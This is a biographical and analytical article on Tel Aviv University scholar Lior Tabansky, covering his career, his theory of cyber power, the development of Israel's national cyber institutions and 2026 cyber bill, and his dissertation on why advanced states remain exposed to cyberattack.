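# Lior Tabansky: career and work on national cyber strategy

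## Education, university posts, teaching and advisory work

Lior Tabansky is a political scientist at Tel Aviv University who studies how states use computer networks against one another and defend the networks they depend on. He heads research at the university's Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center (ICRC) and runs its laboratory for cyber resilience. He wrote *Cybersecurity in Israel* (2015) with Isaac Ben-Israel, a professor and retired general. He wrote his doctoral dissertation on why advanced states remain vulnerable to destructive cyberattack.

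Tabansky studies the exposure of critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, payments and communications whose failure would seriously harm a society. Such systems were targets long before computers. In 1917 Lenin and Trotsky sent their activists to take the post office, the telegraph, the bridges and the railway stations, and in the Second World War Allied bombers attacked ball-bearing factories and railway junctions. Tabansky used both examples to show what was new in a 2011 essay, which Gabi Siboni later reprinted in *Cyberspace and National Security* (2013). Earlier attackers had to get themselves or their weapons past whatever guarded the target, and usually revealed who they were. Once operators had put generators, pumps and signals under computer control and linked the computers to networks, an attacker could try the same thing from abroad and stay anonymous, which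 made armed guards and the threat of retaliation much less effective.

For some years, the best evidence that code could wreck machinery was an experiment at the Idaho National Laboratory, where researchers sent commands to a generator's control system until the generator stopped and blew up. Then, in the summer of 2010, Stuxnet was discovered. Ben-Israel and Tabansky (2011), in *An Interdisciplinary Look at Security Challenges in the Information Age*, described how this self-spreading program worked. It infected Windows computers and searched each one for a certain type of Siemens control software connected to one specific model of industrial controller. It interfered with the controller only where it found that combination, and it hid the change from both the control software and the human operators. It apparently hit the centrifuges at a guarded uranium enrichment plant in Iran. Writing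 a year after the discovery, Ben-Israel and Tabansky noted that most observers blamed a state, but nobody had definitive evidence.

### From system administration to security studies

Tabansky holds a bachelor's degree in political science, a master's in security studies and a doctorate in political science, all from Tel Aviv University. He served in the Israeli Air Force and then built and ran business computer systems, according to Silicon Republic's interview with him, *Cyberattacks could contribute to a dramatic shift in world power* (2017). In that interview, he recalled teaching himself to fix personal computers in the mid-1990s because they did not work as they should. He took jobs as an administrator during his studies because they paid better than other work. In an undated interview with Aviva Zacks of the website Safety Detective, he said he had 15 years of hands-on IT experience.

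The two tracks met around 2003, when he was working on a master's project about information technology in counter-terrorism. Ben-Israel supervised the thesis, a 2005 scholarship from the Richard and Rhoda Goldman Fund helped pay for the research, and the university's school of government published a Hebrew version as a position paper. In that paper, *Anti-Terrorism Struggle in the Information Age*, Tabansky (2007) tried to explain why Palestinian attacks killed 452 Israelis in 2002 and 55 in 2005. He reasoned that an attack takes both will and ability, and since opinion surveys suggested that the will to fight had stayed high, ability must have fallen. He attributed the fall to sensors, drones, networked command systems and the monitored separation barrier, all of which Israel could produce quickly because it had spent decades building a scientific base for wars against larger neighbours.

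The second half of that argument is weaker than the first, because a fall in ability need not come from high technology. Tabansky himself devoted a section to the army's control of territory, which could explain part of the decline. Still, the thesis established his lasting interest in attackers who bypass an army to reach the civilians behind it, and in the technical resources a state can use to respond.

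Ben-Israel headed the air force's operations research branch and the analysis division of air intelligence. He later ran military research and development for the armed forces and the defence ministry, and retired as a major general, according to a biography at Lahav, an executive-education programme. At the university he has led the ICRC, the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security, and the Security Studies Program, where Tabansky took his master's. He supervised Tabansky's doctorate jointly with Azar Gat, a scholar of war whom Tabansky had already thanked in the 2007 paper. He is also a partner in Cyber Security Group, the consultancy where Tabansky became director of strategy. Ben-Israel has therefore been Tabansky's supervisor twice, his co-author, the head of his research centre and a partner in the firm that employed him. Few academics get such access to people who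 have made defence policy, and Tabansky's closeness to them matters when reading his work on Israel.

### The institute essays, 2011–2013

Tabansky's first publications on cyber security came out of the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a think tank in Tel Aviv, where he was a Neubauer research associate in the Cyber Warfare Program. *Dr. Lior Tabansky*, his Tel Aviv University staff biography, describes what he published there between 2011 and 2013 as "the inaugural Israeli cybersecurity scholarship". That is generous, since his first essay cites an article on information warfare that Ben-Israel had published in 2000. In the essay, Tabansky acknowledged that Israelis had been discussing computer warfare for at least a decade, but he found that Israel lacked a public debate.

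In his first essay, *Basic Concepts in Cyber Warfare*, Tabansky (2011) set out a vocabulary for discussing cyber security. He defined cyberspace as interconnected information networks, the computers attached to them and the data they hold, including machines with embedded computers as well as the public internet. He then asked who should judge the threat. The usual method multiplies the probability of an event by the damage it would do, but the damage to a country depends on what its people value, which engineers cannot measure. He argued that computer experts should not handle cyber security alone, just as economists should not set the state budget alone.

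The essay also contains an early forecast, made without figures. Tabansky considered full-scale cyber war improbable because conventional war offered a better return, and he ranked direct harm to essential state services as the greatest danger.

In his second essay, the one on infrastructure protection that Siboni reprinted, Tabansky considered which systems deserve protection. An infrastructure may matter because society relies on it directly, as with the electricity grid, because it has symbolic value, which is why some democracies include monuments, or because of dependencies that nobody has fully mapped. He illustrated these dependencies with two kinds of failure that a cyberattack could cause. In a cascading failure, a fault in a water control system might flood a railway line, stopping trains and interrupting food deliveries. In an escalating failure, the loss of a communications network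 slows repairs to other damaged systems.

He argued from this that the major challenge in protecting infrastructure is "not technical, but strategic and political". The essay includes a table of technical weaknesses, such as default passwords, uninstalled security updates and unread access logs, but their remedies are cheap and familiar. He found that private owners lacked a reason to apply them, in a market that rewards a quick release and treats security as an extra. Siboni, who headed the INSS programme, had proposed a political mechanism that would require new projects to submit a cyber assessment for planning approval, much as they already submit an environmental one.

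Tabansky wrote the most speculative of his institute pieces with Ben-Israel, for the December 2011 issue of INSS's *Military and Strategic Affairs*. They borrowed the philosopher Karl Popper's division of reality into three worlds: material things, mental experiences and objective knowledge. Hardware belongs to the first world and software to the third, where they expected future wars to spread. The practical part of the article has held up better. They proposed four tests for deciding whether a cyberattack is an act of war: whether a state was behind it, what the motive was, whether it needed resources that mainly states possess, and what harm it did or would have done without the defence. They conceded that governments would rarely get answers good enough to base policy on.

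In a 2012 essay, Tabansky argued that most online crime does not threaten national security, and that the figures companies and governments publish for its cost are unreliable and probably inflated. The figures rest on surveys and thin data, and victims of stolen research tend to count the largest profit they had hoped to make as their loss. His example was a hacker who in January 2012 published what looked like 380,000 records of Israelis' personal and credit card details. Only a few thousand were valid, the card companies replaced those cards, and the cardholders lost nothing, yet the media coverage lasted about three weeks.

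He allowed two exceptions. Crime could become so common and lasting that citizens stop trusting the state to protect them, and terrorists could use the black market to buy attack tools they cannot build. He supported the second largely by analogy with physical crime. Palestinian car thieves had supplied vehicles with Israeli plates to the organisers of suicide bombings, and militants had used smugglers' tunnelling skills in an armed raid from Gaza in 2006. These cases are evidence that militants hire criminals, but not that a hired hacker could disable a power station. Tabansky himself noted that the tools on sale lag behind those that states develop.

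### The doctorate and the research centre

By June 2013 he had left the INSS fellowship and was a doctoral student. During his doctorate he was also a senior researcher at Ben-Israel's Yuval Ne'eman Workshop, according to the Journal of Information Warfare's undated author profile, *Lior Tabansky*.

The dissertation, *Explaining National Cyber Insecurity*, compares Singapore, Israel and the United States. Sources differ on its date. In May 2017 Tabansky told Simon Cocking of Irish Tech News that he had just finished it, and a speaker biography from Cyber Week, the university's annual conference, gives the year as 2017 but still lists him as "Mr". The university dates the dissertation to 2018. Most likely, he finished the text in spring 2017 and the university accepted it and conferred the degree the following year.

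By then he was already working at the ICRC, which Tel Aviv University opened in 2014 jointly with the Israeli government's cyber agency in the Prime Minister's Office. Israel Defense's *About the Nature of Cyber Warfare*, which dates from the centre's first two years, names the National Cyber Bureau as the partner. The organisers of Cyber Week (2023) name the National Cyber Directorate, which later absorbed the bureau. They counted more than 50 faculty members and more than 200 researchers, in fields from computer science and engineering to law and the humanities. Most of them are probably not ordinary staff, since Tabansky, then head of research development, told Zacks that the centre runs a fund and awards grants to researchers across the university.

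Tabansky told Silicon Republic that this kind of work is on the fringes of academic life because it moves with current affairs, and that he met "a lot of backlash" for trying to do proper research on it. He compared the centre's influence on policy debate to that of a think tank.

His title has since changed from head of research development to head of research. He also heads a laboratory that grew out of the centre and aims to help countries around Israel and beyond build up their cyber defences. It is called either the Regional Cyber Resilience Laboratory or the Cyber Resilience Laboratory. Tel Aviv University's *Our Team*, which the laboratory updated in May 2026, uses the shorter name and lists him as its head. The core team combines engineers and social scientists and comes from Israel, Britain, Italy and the United States. It works with PROGRESS, a model for assessing the cyber defences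 of a whole economic sector instead of a single firm.

### Teaching and lectures

Tabansky has also taught as an adjunct professor at Tel Aviv University's Coller School of Management, according to *Lior Tabansky*, a copy of his Coller biography in the course directory Coursalytics. The fullest record of his teaching is *Cybersecurity in International Relations*, a course description from Vilnius University in Lithuania. It names him as coordinator of an English-language elective for undergraduates in their sixth semester. The course is worth 5 credits, with 32 contact hours and 103 hours of private study.

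Nearly all the contact time is spent in seminars, each of which combines discussion of the readings, an explanation of the relevant technology and real cases. The topics begin with the politics and technical limits of cyber war, followed by Stuxnet and other attacks, critical infrastructure, private companies, censorship, data breaches, influence campaigns on social media, cybercrime and quantum technology. Seminar work counts for 40 per cent of the mark, and a presentation and a written examination count for 30 per cent each.

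The reading list covers a wider range of views than Tabansky's own and includes none of his publications. Students read strategists such as Martin Libicki and Joseph Nye, as well as Myriam Dunn Cavelty, Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum, who examine how officials and experts come to present computer problems as security threats. One stated aim is to teach students to judge how realistic a cyber war scenario is, technically and politically.

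He has lectured elsewhere as a guest. In April 2023 the University of Bologna invited its master's students in international relations to his lecture on cyber power, held online over two mornings (*Lecture Cyber Power and International Politics by Lior Tabansky (Tel Aviv University)*, 2023). Cyber power is the ability to use cyberspace to gain advantages and influence events elsewhere. He also spoke at CyCon, a conference on cyber conflict, in 2016, and to specialists at the law firm Philip Lee in Dublin in May 2017.

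### Consulting

Alongside his academic posts, Tabansky was director of strategy at Cyber Security Group, the Tel Aviv consultancy in which Ben-Israel is a partner. He seems to have left around May 2017. Silicon Republic still described him as the director that month, but Cocking, who interviewed him after the Dublin event, called him the former director. His university biography also mentions strategic advisory work in Asia and Europe.

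Tabansky's largest known commission was a national cyber strategy. A government agency in what he called "a developed rich country" hired him commercially, and he held discussions with its leadership. The resulting report set out a vision, a list of principles and dozens of policy recommendations. He told Cocking he had stressed to his clients that cyber security extends well beyond IT departments, to how a government organises itself and how a country produces new technology. He also stressed that it is an opportunity for a nation, which officials will miss if they treat it purely as a risk to manage.

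It is hard to establish how much of this the client adopted. Tabansky compared his report with the official strategy that followed and concluded, "I feel I made a significant contribution". Outsiders cannot check his assessment by comparing the two documents, because neither he nor the university has named the country.

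## Cyber power and the account of Israel's cyber strategy

Tabansky takes his definition of cyber power from the American scholar Daniel Kuehl, who described it as the ability to use cyberspace "to create advantages and influence events" elsewhere, whether through diplomacy, information, military force or the economy. By this definition, a country with a stock of attack software has cyber power only if it can use the software to get something it wants outside the network. In an undated research proposal, *Towards a Theory of Cyber Power*, Tabansky treated cybersecurity as only one product of cyber power. A state can also use cyber power to sell technology, win friends or sabotage an enemy's factory.

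The term "cyber power" had no settled meaning when Tabansky took it up. Patrik Maldre, who covered the 2016 CyCon conference for the Estonian think tank ICDS, reported that participants reached limited agreement. Maldre also wondered whether governments think in terms of cyber power at all.

### Strategy as the missing ingredient

Tabansky's 2016 paper for that conference had the same title as the proposal. In it he tried to explain why Western countries remained insecure after spending billions on cyber technology. He blamed a habit of concentrating on what is easy to count, such as malware samples and the number of defenders employed. He argued that better equipment alone had never secured a strategic advantage in earlier periods and that computers had not changed this. He thought Western countries lacked strategy. He quoted the strategist Colin Gray, who had complained that senior people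 in strategic studies mostly ignored cyber issues, while technical experts seldom knew much about strategy.

He analysed strategy as a relationship between ends, ways and means. The ends are the political objectives a country's leaders choose. The means are its resources, including money, people, weapons and influence over trade. The ways are the forms of action that connect the two. They mix hard power (coercion and payment) with soft power (attraction and persuasion).

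Tabansky used Israel as his test case. Its leaders avoid publishing formal strategy documents, but he found the same aims throughout the country's history: better science and technology than its larger neighbours, an alliance with a superpower, early warning of attack and an ultimate deterrent. He argued that cyber technology served these aims as soft power by bringing in export income and foreign investment and by giving Israel expertise to offer friendly governments. His example of hard power was Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's nuclear programme widely attributed to the United States and Israel. Critics had objected that the programme survived and that Iran may have become more determined. Tabansky replied that the operation was meant to damage Iran's capacity, not to change its intentions, and that it had disabled at least 1,000 of about 9,000 centrifuges.

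That reply depends on knowing what the attackers wanted. Neither government has acknowledged the operation, so Tabansky had to infer their goal, and an analyst who infers the goal from the result will nearly always conclude that the strategy worked. The soft-power half has a similar problem, because he conceded that universities and companies serve Israel's strategic goals "not on purpose".

He also found that Israel had gained cyber power before 2011 without a national cyber strategy, a coordinating agency, a unified military command or a national emergency response team. He concluded that formal policy helps but is not essential. This is difficult to reconcile with his main claim. If a strategy can be unwritten, and people can serve it without meaning to, it is hard to say what a country without one would look like. Tabansky quoted the strategist Edward Luttwak's view that every state has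 a grand strategy, whether or not its leaders realize it. But if every state has one, having one cannot explain why Israel did better than others. The explanation would have to be how good or coherent Israel's strategy was, which the paper does not measure.

Outside research supports the historical part of the argument. In *The Theory, Pursuit, and Practice of Cyber power in Israel*, Kyle McCreanor of the University of Calgary also found that older defence doctrines readily justified the cyber strategy Israel adopted in 2011.

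### Innovation systems and meta-governance

Tabansky added two bodies of theory to this framework. One concerns national innovation systems, the firms, universities, agencies and rules through which a country produces and adopts new technology. Researchers have used the concept since the 1980s to explain why some countries grow faster and take up inventions earlier than others. Tabansky uses it to explain where a state's means come from and how well the state can adapt when threats change. He thinks it suits cyber power because the industry depends on constant innovation, so a country cannot succeed by copying a product and making it cheaply in bulk.

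Israel fits the theory well. In the 2016 paper he reported that the country spent a larger share of its national income on research and development than any other, almost double the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Defence research, which those figures exclude, probably added another 1.5 per cent of national income. The number of cyber security start-ups rose from 150 in 2012 to about 300 in 2015. Ifri, a French think tank, calls the sector's economic success undeniable but sees structural weaknesses behind the rapid growth.

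His export figures are less reliable. He gave $6 billion for 2014 and $3.5 billion for 2015, and attributed the fall to foreign companies buying Israeli exporters for a total of $1.3 billion. Purchases on that scale could hardly have removed $2.5 billion of annual sales. He took the 2014 figure from *The Economist* and the 2015 figure from Israeli officials, and the two sources probably counted different things.

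Meta-governance, the other addition, means steering a network of public and private bodies instead of commanding them from the top. It is meant to explain how a government can protect computer networks it does not own. In the research proposal, Tabansky described national cybersecurity as mainly a problem of getting people and organisations to change their behaviour. He argued that the traditional model, in which elected leaders make decisions and officials carry them out, had become rare. Scholars of cyber power had so far applied governance theory only to how the internet itself is run.

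The proposal also drew on research into revolutions in military affairs (shifts in who holds military advantage) to explain why armed forces could no longer protect society from cyberattack.

### Israel's institutions from 2002 to 2017

*Cybersecurity in Israel* covers Israeli policy from the mid-1990s to the plans for a civilian cyber authority in 2015. Tabansky continued this history in *Israel Defense Forces and National Cyber Defense* (2020).

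Around 2000, the defence ministry's research directorate warned other parts of government that critical civilian infrastructure was vulnerable. The National Security Council worked out a response, and on 11 December 2002 the government adopted Resolution B/84. The resolution put selected operators under the supervision of a new unit, Re'em, within the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service. Each operator had to employ security staff to carry out Re'em's instructions, and executives who neglected them faced legal penalties.

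The operators, both private companies and state-owned utilities, also bore the cost of protection, upgrades, backup and recovery, including any equipment that Re'em ordered them to install. Not every industry accepted this easily, and the book has a section on conflicts over the financial sector. The arrangement did not cover small firms, charities or ordinary citizens, who had to protect themselves. The police dealt only with strictly defined cybercrime.

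After the discovery of Stuxnet in 2010, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked Ben-Israel, who then chaired the National Council for Research and Development, to review the whole cyber field. Eighty experts from the armed forces, ministries, universities and research institutes worked for six months in eight subcommittees, one of them classified. They considered how to deal with cyber threats, how to make Israel one of the world's top five cyber powers by 2015, and what infrastructure that would require.

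The government accepted their recommendations in Resolution 3611 of 7 August 2011, which Tabansky regards as Israel's first national cyber strategy. It created the National Cyber Bureau in the Prime Minister's Office to advise the prime minister, recommend policy, define each year the threat that defenders should prepare for, run exercises, and promote research and industry. The resolution did not apply to the army, the police, the intelligence services or the defence establishment, which continued to protect themselves.

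No agency was yet responsible for protecting most civilian networks. A 2014 task force, also led by Ben-Israel, recommended creating one, and the government established the National Cyber Security Authority through Resolution 2444 of 15 February 2015. The government gave the authority no law-enforcement role so that organisations would trust it enough to cooperate. Edward Snowden had exposed mass surveillance by American and allied agencies in 2013, and this made people uneasy that Re'em, a Shin Bet unit, had access to civilian networks. Re'em moved to the new authority over about a year. Buki Carmeli, the authority's first head, compared it to a public water system whose staff would deal with contamination without suspecting whoever caused it.

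The bureau and the authority were separate so that daily emergencies would not crowd out long-term work. Within two years the government came to prefer a simpler hierarchy, and Resolution 3270 of 17 December 2017 merged the two into the National Cyber Directorate. The directorate remains the responsible body, under Yossi Karadi, whom Netanyahu appointed in May 2025.

### From cooperation to a cyber law

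In the 2020 article, Tabansky called the strategy "entirely cooperative". The directorate did not intend to introduce new regulations and preferred to work with each industry's existing regulators. This is meta-governance in practice, but the system as a whole was never entirely cooperative, because operators of critical infrastructure had been under binding orders since 2002.

The record since then suggests that cooperation was not enough. In June 2026, Ynetnews reported in *Government indifference, exposed databases* that the directorate's guidelines for each sector had largely remained "recommendations only". Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler pointed out in a column for *The Times of Israel* that many businesses were under no cyber regulation at all. According to *The Jerusalem Post*, the State Comptroller found that from 2020 until June 2025 the directorate did not submit its required half-yearly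 reports on the protection of Israel's computer systems to the prime minister, a parliamentary committee and others.

The directorate has wanted a law for nearly a decade. Until now it has operated mainly under government resolutions, and the government's January 2026 draft was the third attempt in recent years, according to law.co.il's *Israel Publishes Draft Bill on National Cyber Protection* (2026). In notes to the government's bill of 27 May 2026, the drafters wrote that many organisations protect themselves too little, mainly because they do not fully consider the risk. Tabansky had made a similar point about private owners in his institute essays.

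The bill would require every organisation to take reasonable protective measures, according to the law firm Gornitzky's *National Cyber Defense Bill* (2026). "Essential" organisations in sectors such as energy, health and communications would also have to meet a minimum standard and report significant attacks. The head of the directorate could order them to deal with an urgent risk. Most violations would carry a penalty of 640,000 shekels, and executives could be personally liable. Karadi said in January that the law would make cybersecurity a national interest "rather than a voluntary decision by each organization", according to All Israel News (2026).

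The bill would, however, let ministers regulate their own sectors while the directorate coordinated them and gave professional guidance, rather than restore command from a single centre. The Israel Democracy Institute (2026), in its opinion on the January draft, described this as a "managed decentralised" arrangement. It is compatible with Tabansky's theory, since a government can steer a network and still penalise members who ignore it. The bill is harder to reconcile with his claim that formal elements are dispensable.

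The Knesset, Israel's parliament, unanimously passed the bill in the first of three required readings on 8 June 2026. Before the vote, The Jerusalem Post predicted that the approaching election would delay the bill's completion until at least 2027. The Knesset went into recess in July, and the bill does not appear to have advanced since.

Karadi offers some evidence in favour of the existing system. In an interview with The Jerusalem Post on 22 November 2026, after the election, he said no cyberattack had significantly disrupted Israeli life in three years of war. He is assessing his own organisation, but he acknowledged successful attacks on smaller organisations and individuals. If he is right, Israel has done better where the state has issued binding orders since 2002 than where it has relied on advice. The orders may not be the only reason for the difference, because critical infrastructure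 also receives more attention than small firms.

### An insider account

Much of the history of these institutions comes from people who helped to build them. Ben-Israel led the 2010 review, which has its own chapter in the book, and the task force that recommended the authority, which is covered in another. Resolution 3611 required the bureau's head to draw up a work plan along lines Ben-Israel had set out, including a request that the higher-education authorities consider an academic cyber research centre. The bureau then helped to found the ICRC, where Tabansky and Ben-Israel both worked. They thank the bureau in the acknowledgements for supporting the publication, and one section of the book assesses the bureau's initiatives.

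The note on Tabansky in the 2020 article openly advertises the book as the first comprehensive "insider" account, and the publisher's series invites officials to explain their own countries' strategies. Even with that disclosure, the book is a poor basis for judging whether the policies worked.

Inside access is more useful for establishing what happened, because Israeli secrecy is an obstacle to outside research. Tabansky complained in 2020 that the army hides much of its activity even from its own competing branches, and that critical assessment is difficult without shared facts. Tabansky and his co-author could interview officials and knew how the review had worked. Even critics of Israeli policy cite the book for its institutional history. Readers can check the dates and powers of each body against the government's resolutions, but not Tabansky's statement that the Shin Bet never abused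 its access to civilian infrastructure.

Tommaso De Zan reviewed *Cybersecurity in Israel* in *The International Spectator* in 2016. He called it "a valuable piece, written in a concise yet exhaustive way", and recommended it to experts who wanted to understand a major cyber actor. His praise comes from extracts on the publisher's page for the book, which is unlikely to include criticism. The extracts are good evidence that an outside specialist found the book informative, but little evidence of whether it was critical enough of its subject.

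Fabio Cristiano of Leiden University was much more critical of the Israeli model. In *Israel* (2020), a chapter in a handbook on cyber strategy, he argued that the country conflates military strategy, civilian governance and the promotion of its security industry. Conscripts learn their skills in intelligence units and take them to start-ups that the state helps to finance. Foreign governments that come to rely on the start-ups' products give Israel political support in return. He concluded that the 2017 reform had "consigned an important sector of Israeli society to its security and defense elites".

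Cristiano described that reform as a merger of military and civilian tracks. Tabansky's version is more accurate here, since both merged bodies were civilian agencies in the Prime Minister's Office. The 2026 bill also exempts the army, the intelligence services and the police. But formal separation does not settle the larger charge, because people and money can still move between military and civilian bodies. Karadi, for example, is a reserve brigadier general.

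Tabansky and Cristiano agree on many of the facts. Tabansky also described military service as a source of skills for technology companies, and he counted exports and diplomatic benefits as signs of cyber power. He presented this as success, while Cristiano saw it as the militarisation of civilian life. Cristiano also discussed the harm to others, citing 43 members of the signals intelligence service, Unit 8200, who disclosed in 2014 that it constantly exploited Palestinians' private data. Tabansky's 2020 article covers the unit's reputation and alleged foreign operations but not this. His framework gave him no reason to include it, because in that framework power depends on whether a state achieves its ends, not on whether the ends or the harm are acceptable.

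### Generalising from one country

Tabansky meant the Israeli case to support a general theory. In *Cybersecurity Theory Development*, an undated project outline, he said he chose Israel because of its high reputation. A case chosen for its success can suggest an explanation but is a weak test of one, because other countries with the same features may have failed. Israel's success may also owe more to conscription, constant conflict, exceptional spending on research or its large defence budget than to its strategy. Tabansky put that budget at 5 to 6 per cent of national income, roughly four times the average for Western democracies.

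In the 2016 paper, Tabansky warned that advising other countries to invest more in research, or to attract foreign companies, would repeat the mistake of concentrating on means rather than ends. Other countries can more safely borrow his way of analysing the problem, which is to establish what a state wants before considering whether its technology helps. This approach is useful to a policy adviser, but it does not predict which states will gain cyber power.

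In the research proposal, Tabansky planned a broader test using case studies of Italy and Singapore, to be developed with colleagues in those countries. He did use Singapore as a case in his dissertation, but to explain vulnerability rather than cyber power. The Italian study does not seem to have been published.

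## Why advanced states stay exposed to cyberattack

In his dissertation, Tabansky asked why even the most developed countries remain vulnerable to physically destructive cyberattacks by foreign states on important domestic targets. The US Navy and Air Force, for example, protect an American power station against foreign bombers, but a foreign state that attacked through the station's computers would face only the owner's security staff.

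Tabansky's answer, which he also set out in interviews and articles, has four premises:

1. The first duty of a state is to protect its society from foreign attack.
2. Cyberattack allows a foreign state to bypass the armed forces and damage civilian targets directly.
3. Defence establishments have often resisted deep change in peacetime.
4. In the United States, Israel and Singapore, the defence ministry is not responsible for protecting civilian targets from cyberattack.

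Tabansky concluded that advanced states stay exposed because of a failure of defence adaptation, the process by which armed forces and defence ministries change their organisation and doctrine when threats change. On this view, more money or better technology would not solve the problem. Few would dispute that the state has a duty to protect its citizens, but it could give that job to the police or a civilian agency instead of the army.

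### The explanations he rejects

Tabansky told Cocking in 2017 that he had refuted the "commonsense" explanations for cyber insecurity. He rejected several of them around 2021 in an essay for The National Interest, *Cyber Defense Without State-Grade Defenders Will Always Fail*. He argued that the cause could not be a lack of powerful military and intelligence services, large budgets, a leading computer industry or ample awareness of the danger, because the United States has all of these. The US National Research Council had described the risk to power, communications, aviation and finance as early as 1991. In *Virtually Defenseless*, Prieto (2021) also found the country still struggling nearly 25 years after its first warnings about the internet.

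However, the American think tank Defense Priorities points out that most of the federal government's cyber resources go to the Defense Department. A hospital or a town council can therefore be short of money and staff even in a country that spends heavily on cyber operations. Tabansky could reply that this supports his argument, because the department does not protect hospitals, but money would still be part of the explanation.

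His two main examples in the essay also fit the dissertation's question poorly, because neither involved the kind of physical destruction that the dissertation is about. In late 2014, North Korean attackers wiped thousands of computers at Sony Pictures, published its internal emails and threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about assassinating Kim Jong-un. The big chains dropped the film and Sony cancelled its release. Tabansky concluded that North Korea had publicly deterred the United States. That overstates the result, because Sony released the film online and in independent cinemas about a week later. In the other example, according to a 2018 American indictment, members of the Mabna Institute in Tehran targeted more than 100,000 professors at 320 universities and stole research for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Both cases are evidence that isolated states can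 reach American civilians.

The Iranians needed no research of their own to send deceptive emails and try common passwords on many accounts, methods that ordinary precautions can often stop. Tabansky told Silicon Republic that four basic measures would deal with 94 per cent of breaches but that people fail to use them. This suggests that the blame lies with the careless owners he had criticised in his institute essays rather than the armed forces. Both explanations could be right if neglect accounts for most breaches and the lack of a state defender accounts for the few that only a state could carry out, though the Iranian thefts would then be a result of neglect.

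### Why defence establishments resist change

Tabansky's dissertation takes research on military innovation, which political scientists and historians have pursued for over six decades, and applies it to the protection of civilian infrastructure. In his reading of the research, armed forces do prepare for future wars, contrary to the old joke that generals always prepare for the last one, and they seldom deny that the world is changing. They fail to adapt because they are unwilling, because nobody forces them to, or because they cannot. He quotes Stephen Peter Rosen of Harvard, who wrote that theory suggests large bureaucracies are "designed not to change".

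Tabansky relied on three studies in particular. His supervisor Azar Gat studied theories of mechanised war and found that technology alone neither causes innovation nor determines its direction. Frederic Bergerson explained how the US Army rebuilt its own aviation between 1942 and 1970, when a few reformers inside the army opposed official policy and worked to change it. Rosen found that innovation depends on new promotion routes for younger officers, because without them an ambitious officer has little reason to specialise in an untested way of fighting.

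These studies mostly concern how armed forces change the way they fight, but Tabansky's problem is how to protect civilian organisations such as power companies, a job governments have generally not given to soldiers. American law has restricted the army's role in domestic policing since 1878, and Israel's government deliberately chose a civilian agency for the job. The lack of a military role may therefore reflect politicians' choices more than officers' resistance. Tabansky's essay gives no example of a defence ministry refusing the job when its government tried to assign it, which would be evidence of resistance.

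Tabansky does describe something close to it in his 2020 article on the Israeli army. In June 2015 the army announced it would unite its defensive and offensive cyber units under one command by 2017, but later reversed the plan. He also mentions friction between the air and ground forces over a single military network. These are signs of a bureaucracy that finds change difficult, although they concern the army's own systems.

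The same article contains evidence that armies can adapt. After Iraqi missiles hit Israeli cities in 1991, and after later terrorist and rocket attacks, Israel gradually added defence of the home front to its security doctrine, and the army invested in technology for it. This is consistent with Tabansky's emphasis on peacetime. It also suggests a simpler explanation. Armies may not have taken on civilian cyber defence because no cyberattack has yet done comparable harm to the public.

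American forces have also changed more than he acknowledged. In the essay he wrote that no branch of the US military accepted the mission of defending the homeland from foreign cyberattack. But by December 2021 the head of US Cyber Command had acknowledged operations to disrupt ransomware groups, criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment. According to Fortune's *US must do what it takes to achieve national security* (2021), changes to strategy, policy and legislation in 2018 had made these operations possible. Disrupting an attacker abroad is a form of homeland defence, though it does not protect a hospital the way securing its network would.

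### The predicted revolution

Tabansky argues more broadly that cyberattack is bringing about a revolution in military affairs, which depends on new doctrine and organisation as well as new technology. A standard example is the fall of France in 1940. The French had about as many tanks as the Germans, but the Germans had concentrated theirs in armoured divisions and coordinated them with aircraft by radio. In *Towards a Theory of Cyber Power*, Tabansky predicted that even the most technologically developed states would probably be on the losing side of an imminent cyber revolution unless scholars developed this framework.

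In his May 2017 interview with Silicon Republic, he compared the change to the industrial revolution and predicted "dramatic shifts in world power" if Western societies did not adapt. He especially criticised the United States. Americans had been the first to develop the field and publish its implications, he said, but they kept complaining about China and then Russia while their governments failed to protect companies and citizens, and perhaps were "not even trying". He also agreed with the interviewer that the West had wrongly emphasised surveillance over defence.

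Many scholars doubt that cyberattack is so powerful. Thomas Rid, whom Tabansky told Cocking he follows for useful insights, argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013) that known cyberattacks were sabotage, espionage or subversion and that none amounted to an act of war. Russia had attacked Ukrainian civilian infrastructure through computer networks for nearly a decade before it invaded in 2022, but Gavin Wilde, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, judged its cyber performance in the full-scale war "underwhelming and non-decisive". He thought the choice of civilian targets was probably one reason. An earlier Carnegie paper (2023) also took a more subdued view of cyber warfare than most people had held before the war, but warned that countries use such attacks in very different ways.

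On the other side of the debate, Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Offensive Cyber Operations As a Tool of War* describes Stuxnet as a substitute for the air raids that would otherwise have been needed. It also lists later attacks that stopped work at an Iranian shipping terminal in May 2020 and disrupted petrol stations across the country in December 2023. *Cyber Effects in Warfare* (2024) found that both sides had made impressive cases and that definite conclusions were hard to reach.

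The doubts weaken Tabansky's forecast of a shift in world power more than his claim that advanced states are exposed. A country can be dangerously exposed to attacks on its water or electricity even if such attacks would never win a war, and in 2011 he thought full-scale cyber war improbable. To shift world power, attackers would have to cause enough damage, often enough, to change what governments do, and Russia did not manage that in Ukraine.

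### What three countries can show

The dissertation compares how the United States, Israel and Singapore protect critical infrastructure and the national strategies they follow. Tabansky told Cocking that the three governments accept different degrees of responsibility for cyber security, but that none makes its defence ministry responsible for protecting civilian targets. Singapore has a civilian Cyber Security Agency, and in the United States the Department of Homeland Security leads the protection of civilian networks. The Defense Department helps the rest of the country only in a cyber emergency. Tabansky objected in the National Interest essay that this help would come too late, even if the military succeeded.

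The comparison is much better at ruling out explanations than at supporting the one Tabansky prefers. The United States has far larger armed forces and intelligence agencies than Singapore, yet both remained exposed, so size and spending are evidently not enough to protect a country. Tabansky's preferred explanation is that none of the three countries has a defence ministry responsible for civilian networks. But all three also depend heavily on computers, buy much of the same commercial software and leave many essential services to companies, and any of these shared features could be the cause. To separate them, he would need to find out whether a country whose armed forces do guard civilian networks is safer.

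The countries may also differ in how exposed they are. In the Silicon Republic interview, Tabansky said Israel was in a relatively good position compared with other Western democracies, though far from the ideal. Israel's defence ministry has no more responsibility for civilian networks than its counterparts in the other countries, so the advantage must come from something else, perhaps Israel's binding orders to infrastructure operators.

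### Soldiers or civilians

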